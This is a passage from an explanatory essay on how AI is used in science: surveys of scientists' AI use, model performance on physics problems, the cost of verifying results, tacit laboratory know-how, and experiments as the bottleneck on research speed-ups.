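Theoretical physics is a useful comparison because, like mathematics, it needs no laboratory. In their audit, Ansari and colleagues found that the best models answer most well-posed physics questions correctly. They also tried several open problems in theoretical physics with the same kind of GPT-based agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems.

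This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper's conclusion doesn't name the problems or give a budget, and most attempts on open problems fail in mathematics too. At the 3% success rate that GPT-6 Astra had on Bloom's Erdős problems, an agent that tried five problems would fail on all of them about 86% of the time. And on OpenProblemBench, Astra did much better in physics than in mathematics, though the mathematics problems were broader. Ansari and colleagues also cite recent papers in which models derived new physics results with expert guidance or an outside check on the answer.

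A more basic difficulty is that a physics problem is rarely stated exactly. The solver has to decide what to leave out, and the answer holds only where those simplifications do. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got this wrong even on closed-answer questions. In all four attempts at a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used the rule that the centre of mass keeps moving as if there had been no explosion, and applied it to the places where the fragments land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places may not be their positions at any one moment. In three attempts at another question, it copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

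An answer key exposed these errors, but open problems don't have one. Lean can check the reasoning only after someone has written the physical assumptions as exact statements, and even then it would accept a valid deduction from a wrong assumption about the fragments.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz got better results by letting Claude look for problems that suited it, as he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), an essay that Anthropic published. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until Schwartz worked with specialists who could steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields.

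### What scientists use AI for

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of AI in working science. The report, published in September by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, draws on about 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Programs removed schoolwork and anything unrelated to work from the conversations, kept only those from occupations in which research is common, and then picked out the scientific exchanges.

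According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), this left about 360,000 conversations that probably concerned real research tasks. Quantitative analysis and modelling made up about 42% of them, and writing and communicating results came next. The 637 scientists in the survey, from the United States and Britain, gave these answers about their own work:

| What the scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
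| They use AI every day | 46.6% |
| Their main bottleneck has moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, in the past two years | 43.5% |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are their main constraint (all fields) | 24% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are their main constraint (physical sciences and engineering) | 30% |

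About three-quarters of the scientists surveyed said that AI saved them time, on average 6.9 hours a week, but they spend some of that time checking its output. Mihai Codreanu, a lead author of the study, whom Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved hours on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

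Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The scientists also estimated their own savings, which people do badly. They named experiments and data collection most often as the constraint, but three-quarters named something else.

The growing backlog is not clear evidence of lost discoveries either, because it is easy to add a bad idea to a list. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't specifically assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth testing.

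Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of sessions with Claude. Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time and accounts for 33.7% of Claude sessions, and for 48.1% of sessions with the programming tool Claude Code. A language model scored how well AI could in theory do each research task. Scientists almost never used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth of tasks, which contains most physical tasks.

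Anthropic's classifier picked the right task for 69% of 5,000 invented transcripts, but the results for broad categories hardly changed when the researchers kept only the sessions classified with high confidence. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) of OpenAI found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

Such figures show where scientists use AI, but not how much it helps them. A chemist might get more from one good answer about a failed reaction than from fifty edited paragraphs. A randomised trial is a better test of whether AI helps in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted a sequence of tasks that included growing cells, copying DNA and producing a virus. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet.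 Four of the 77 people with a model completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without one.

So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a large benefit. Its results are compatible with a model making success anywhere from four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial can't show what current ones would do. The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with a model succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without. This comparison can mislead if different kinds of people dropped out of each group, and the difference among all participants was just short of statistical significance.

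### The price of a check

Astra's official run on Bloom's Erdős problems cost $10,200 per solution, for 34 attempts at $300 each, and Lean checked the results almost for free. If each candidate solution had needed a laboratory experiment at a hypothetical $5,000, the 34 attempts would have cost 34 × ($300 + $5,000), or about $180,000.

Cheaper computing would help the mathematician far more than the laboratory scientist.

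| Cost of one AI attempt | Cost per success if checks are free | Cost per success if each candidate needs a $5,000 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $10,200 | $180,200 |
| $3 | $102 | $170,102 |

A hundredfold fall in the price of an attempt saves 99% of the cost in mathematics and less than 6% in the laboratory.

Experiments can also give wrong answers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive for 5% of candidates with no effect. If one of 34 candidates has a real effect, testing them all gives on average 0.8 true positives and 1.65 false ones, so only about a third of the positives are real. Repeating the experiment on the positives raises the share to about 89% but costs more and takes longer.

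The cost of checking results also matters for training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Scoring a million attempts with $5,000 experiments would cost $5 billion. It would also be slow. According to the blog post *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that synthesises materials, worked through 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace, a million would take about 800 years. A thousand such laboratories could finish within a year, but they would first have to be built.

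AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows what AI can do when the experiments needed to check its predictions have already been done. Laboratories had spent decades measuring and publishing protein structures, so AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured structures. Most questions in biology have no comparable collection of measurements.

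However, some laboratory checks are becoming cheap. In July the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for the DREAM Cloud Lab, according to DeepTech. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and automated equipment will make and test them and send the data back to the model. The laboratory plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, at about $67 each. With a $67 test, the cost per success in the example above would be about $12,500, not much more than with a free check.

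That price depends on the laboratory meeting its target, and the grant may not cover every cost. Testing whether a protein does what its designer intended is also simpler than testing what causes a disease. But the example suggests that the cost of checking results separates the fields where AI has advanced more from those where it has advanced less, and that some laboratory sciences could join mathematics in the first group.

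How easily answers can be checked may also influence which questions people ask. In the Google survey, more than 60% of scientists said AI had broadened their outlook or drawn them to more ambitious topics. Yet nearly half said it encouraged them to choose safer, incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. DeepTech compares this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

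### Know-how that nobody has written down

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that language models learn from language that groups of people have already invented. His 1974 paper *The TEA Set* was an early study of what scientists leave out of their papers. It followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The design was fairly simple, and the published articles described it.

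None of the laboratories that Collins studied built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one work. Talking to someone who knew a lot about the laser but had never built one was not enough.

Some of the missing knowledge was held by people who didn't know they had it. In later accounts, Collins described a wire between two of the laser's parts that had to be short. Some builders had kept it short by copying a layout that worked, without realising that the length mattered, so they wouldn't have known to mention it in an article.

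Mathematicians have tacit knowledge too, but checking a finished Lean proof doesn't require it. Volunteers compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines within about a day without visiting him, because the files contained everything needed to check the proof. A paper about a laser or a difficult cell line doesn't contain everything a reader needs to repeat the work.

Developers have tried to give AI systems some of this know-how through "skills", which are instruction files, often plain text, that tell an agent how to do a task and what to produce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a computational biologist, Natasha Latysheva, who has turned parts of her research process into skills. This works for know-how that scientists can put into words when asked, but it wouldn't have captured the length of the wire.

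Google DeepMind gives coaxing a cell line into growing as an example of the craft that models lack. Yet novices in the randomised trial seemed to gain most from a language model on cell culture. Perhaps more of that craft is in text than scientists assume, or a model that answers questions while the work is going wrong may do some of what an experienced colleague would. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right, and its participants were beginners, who have the most to gain from ordinary written advice.

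Automation might remove part of the problem, because a robot does only what its program specifies. Once a procedure works on one machine, another laboratory with the same machine can copy the program. Somebody still has to get the procedure working first, and two laboratories may differ in their materials or their air without knowing that the difference matters. According to DeepTech, Anthropic has tried connecting its models to liquid-handling equipment, robot arms and measuring instruments. Records from such equipment could eventually give a model the kind of knowledge Collins's laser builders got from visiting one another, but only about things the instruments measure.

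### The slowest step

Suppose that AI makes part of a project faster and leaves the rest alone. If that part took a share s of the original time, and AI makes it k times faster, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Speeding up one part of a project can't shorten the time the other parts take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 70 of them at a computer. If AI does the computer work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.7 days. The other 30 days don't change, so the project takes 30.7 days, which is about 3.3 times faster. If only 30 of the 100 days are computer work, the project still takes 70.3 days.

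| How much faster AI makes the computer work | Whole project, if 70% is computer work | Whole project, if 30% is computer work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 times faster | 1.37 times faster |
| 100 times | 3.3 times faster | 1.42 times faster |
| Instant | 3.3 times faster | 1.43 times faster |

For the project that is mostly laboratory work, the difference between a good AI system and an infinitely fast one is almost nothing.

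In Anthropic's figures, gathering data takes 28.6% of research time across all fields. If data gathering stayed at today's speed and all other research tasks became instant, research would go about 3.5 times faster. This is only a rough guide, because a computer scientist may gather data from websites while a chemist has to produce it.

In the Korean summary of Anthropic's study, an economic model estimates that current AI abilities make output in statistics and computer science about twice what it would be without AI. If AI automated every step that isn't physical, output in those fields would be up to 15 or 16 times as high. By the simple formula, that ceiling means only 6% or 7% of the work stays at its old speed. Anthropic's researchers present these numbers as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, and the company has an interest in large numbers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026),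 a news report on the study, names laboratory work as the limit on progress in biology and chemistry.

The formula treats every step as separate, but economists have also studied steps that depend on one another. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's value depends on the quality of each worker's step, multiplied together. Excellent work on one step can't make up for failure on another, so the weakest step largely determines the result. Research often works this way, since a brilliant hypothesis is worth little after a botched test. Liao and colleagues likewise caution that AI gains on some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

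DeepTech illustrates this with a research group that proposed 10 promising candidates a month and could test eight. AI raises the number of candidates to 100, but the laboratory can then test only 10. The group tests 25% more candidates, and the other 90 wait to be tested.

Kremer's theory also implies that fixing a weak link becomes more valuable as the other links improve. A laboratory gains more from testing one more idea if the ideas are better. This may be why AI companies have begun to open laboratories, which they don't need for their own products. In addition to Anthropic's laboratory, there is a Google DeepMind one inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London.

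### Fewer, better or faster experiments

DeepTech's example omits the fact that a group with 100 candidates can choose which 10 to test. If one candidate in ten is right, testing 10 at random would find one on average. If AI could rank the candidates perfectly, the 10 tests would find all 10 that are right, and the group would make ten times as many discoveries in the same laboratory. No system ranks ideas perfectly, but even moderately good ranking could increase discoveries substantially.

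Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses, provides some evidence for this. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates based on the literature and his long experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

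José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave Co-Scientist a problem that his team had spent most of a decade on: how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. The team had an answer but had not published it. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Google confirmed that the system had not seen the result, although the published literature may have contained parts of it. Penadés thought the suggestion would have saved his team years, which suggests that AI can shorten experimental work, because laboratories spend some of their time testing wrong ideas. But the ranking seemed impressive only because his team already had the evidence. Without it, somebody would still have had to test the five explanations.

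A model trained to judge ideas could have a similar effect, and it wouldn't need to be as reliable as Lean. In the example with the $5,000 experiment, a model that rejects 90% of the wrong candidates and keeps every right one would reduce the number of experiments per success from 34 to about four, and the cost per success from about $180,000 to about $32,000. If the model also rejected half of the right candidates, the cost would be about $58,000, still less than a third of the original.

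Such judges already work in mathematics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with one that checks them for flaws, using ordinary language, and it solved six of the ten problems in First Proof's February round. A judge of laboratory ideas would have to learn from laboratory results, which are scarce. Using several judges might not help much. On the materials benchmark FrontierMat, different models often gave the same wrong answer, so a panel of them could easily agree on a mistake. A judge trained on past results may also reject the surprising ideas that matter most. Similarly, Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents can drift towards what is already known when its developers tune them for caution.

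Simulation avoids the need for an experiment, and it works well when scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power to calculate their consequences. Living things are harder to simulate. Hall reports that simulating more complex experiments requires more complex models, and that the data for training those models is hard to get.

*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) describes the computational biologist Thomas Burger's distinction between two uses of AI output. When a model suggests a drug that a laboratory then tests, a mistake wastes time and money, but when a model fills in missing measurements that scientists treat as data, a mistake becomes part of the evidence. AlphaFold 3 can generate "hallucinated structures" in regions of a protein that have no fixed shape, though its low confidence scores can warn researchers. Burger's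 distinction implies that a simulation can reduce the number of experiments but can't replace the experiment that confirms the result, unless other experiments have already shown that the simulation is accurate for similar cases.

Robots make experiments cheaper but do not remove the need for them. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that automation still covers few kinds of experiment, "mostly some chemistry experiments". Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, which is one reason the National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them.

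Robots let a laboratory run more experiments, but they don't shorten the time that a reaction or a cell line needs. This matters less when experiments can run side by side. With enough equipment, screening 10,000 molecules against one target takes little longer than screening ten. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, and cells need three weeks to grow before anyone can measure them, a laboratory can complete only about 17 rounds a year, however many robots it owns and however quickly an AI system decides what to try next.
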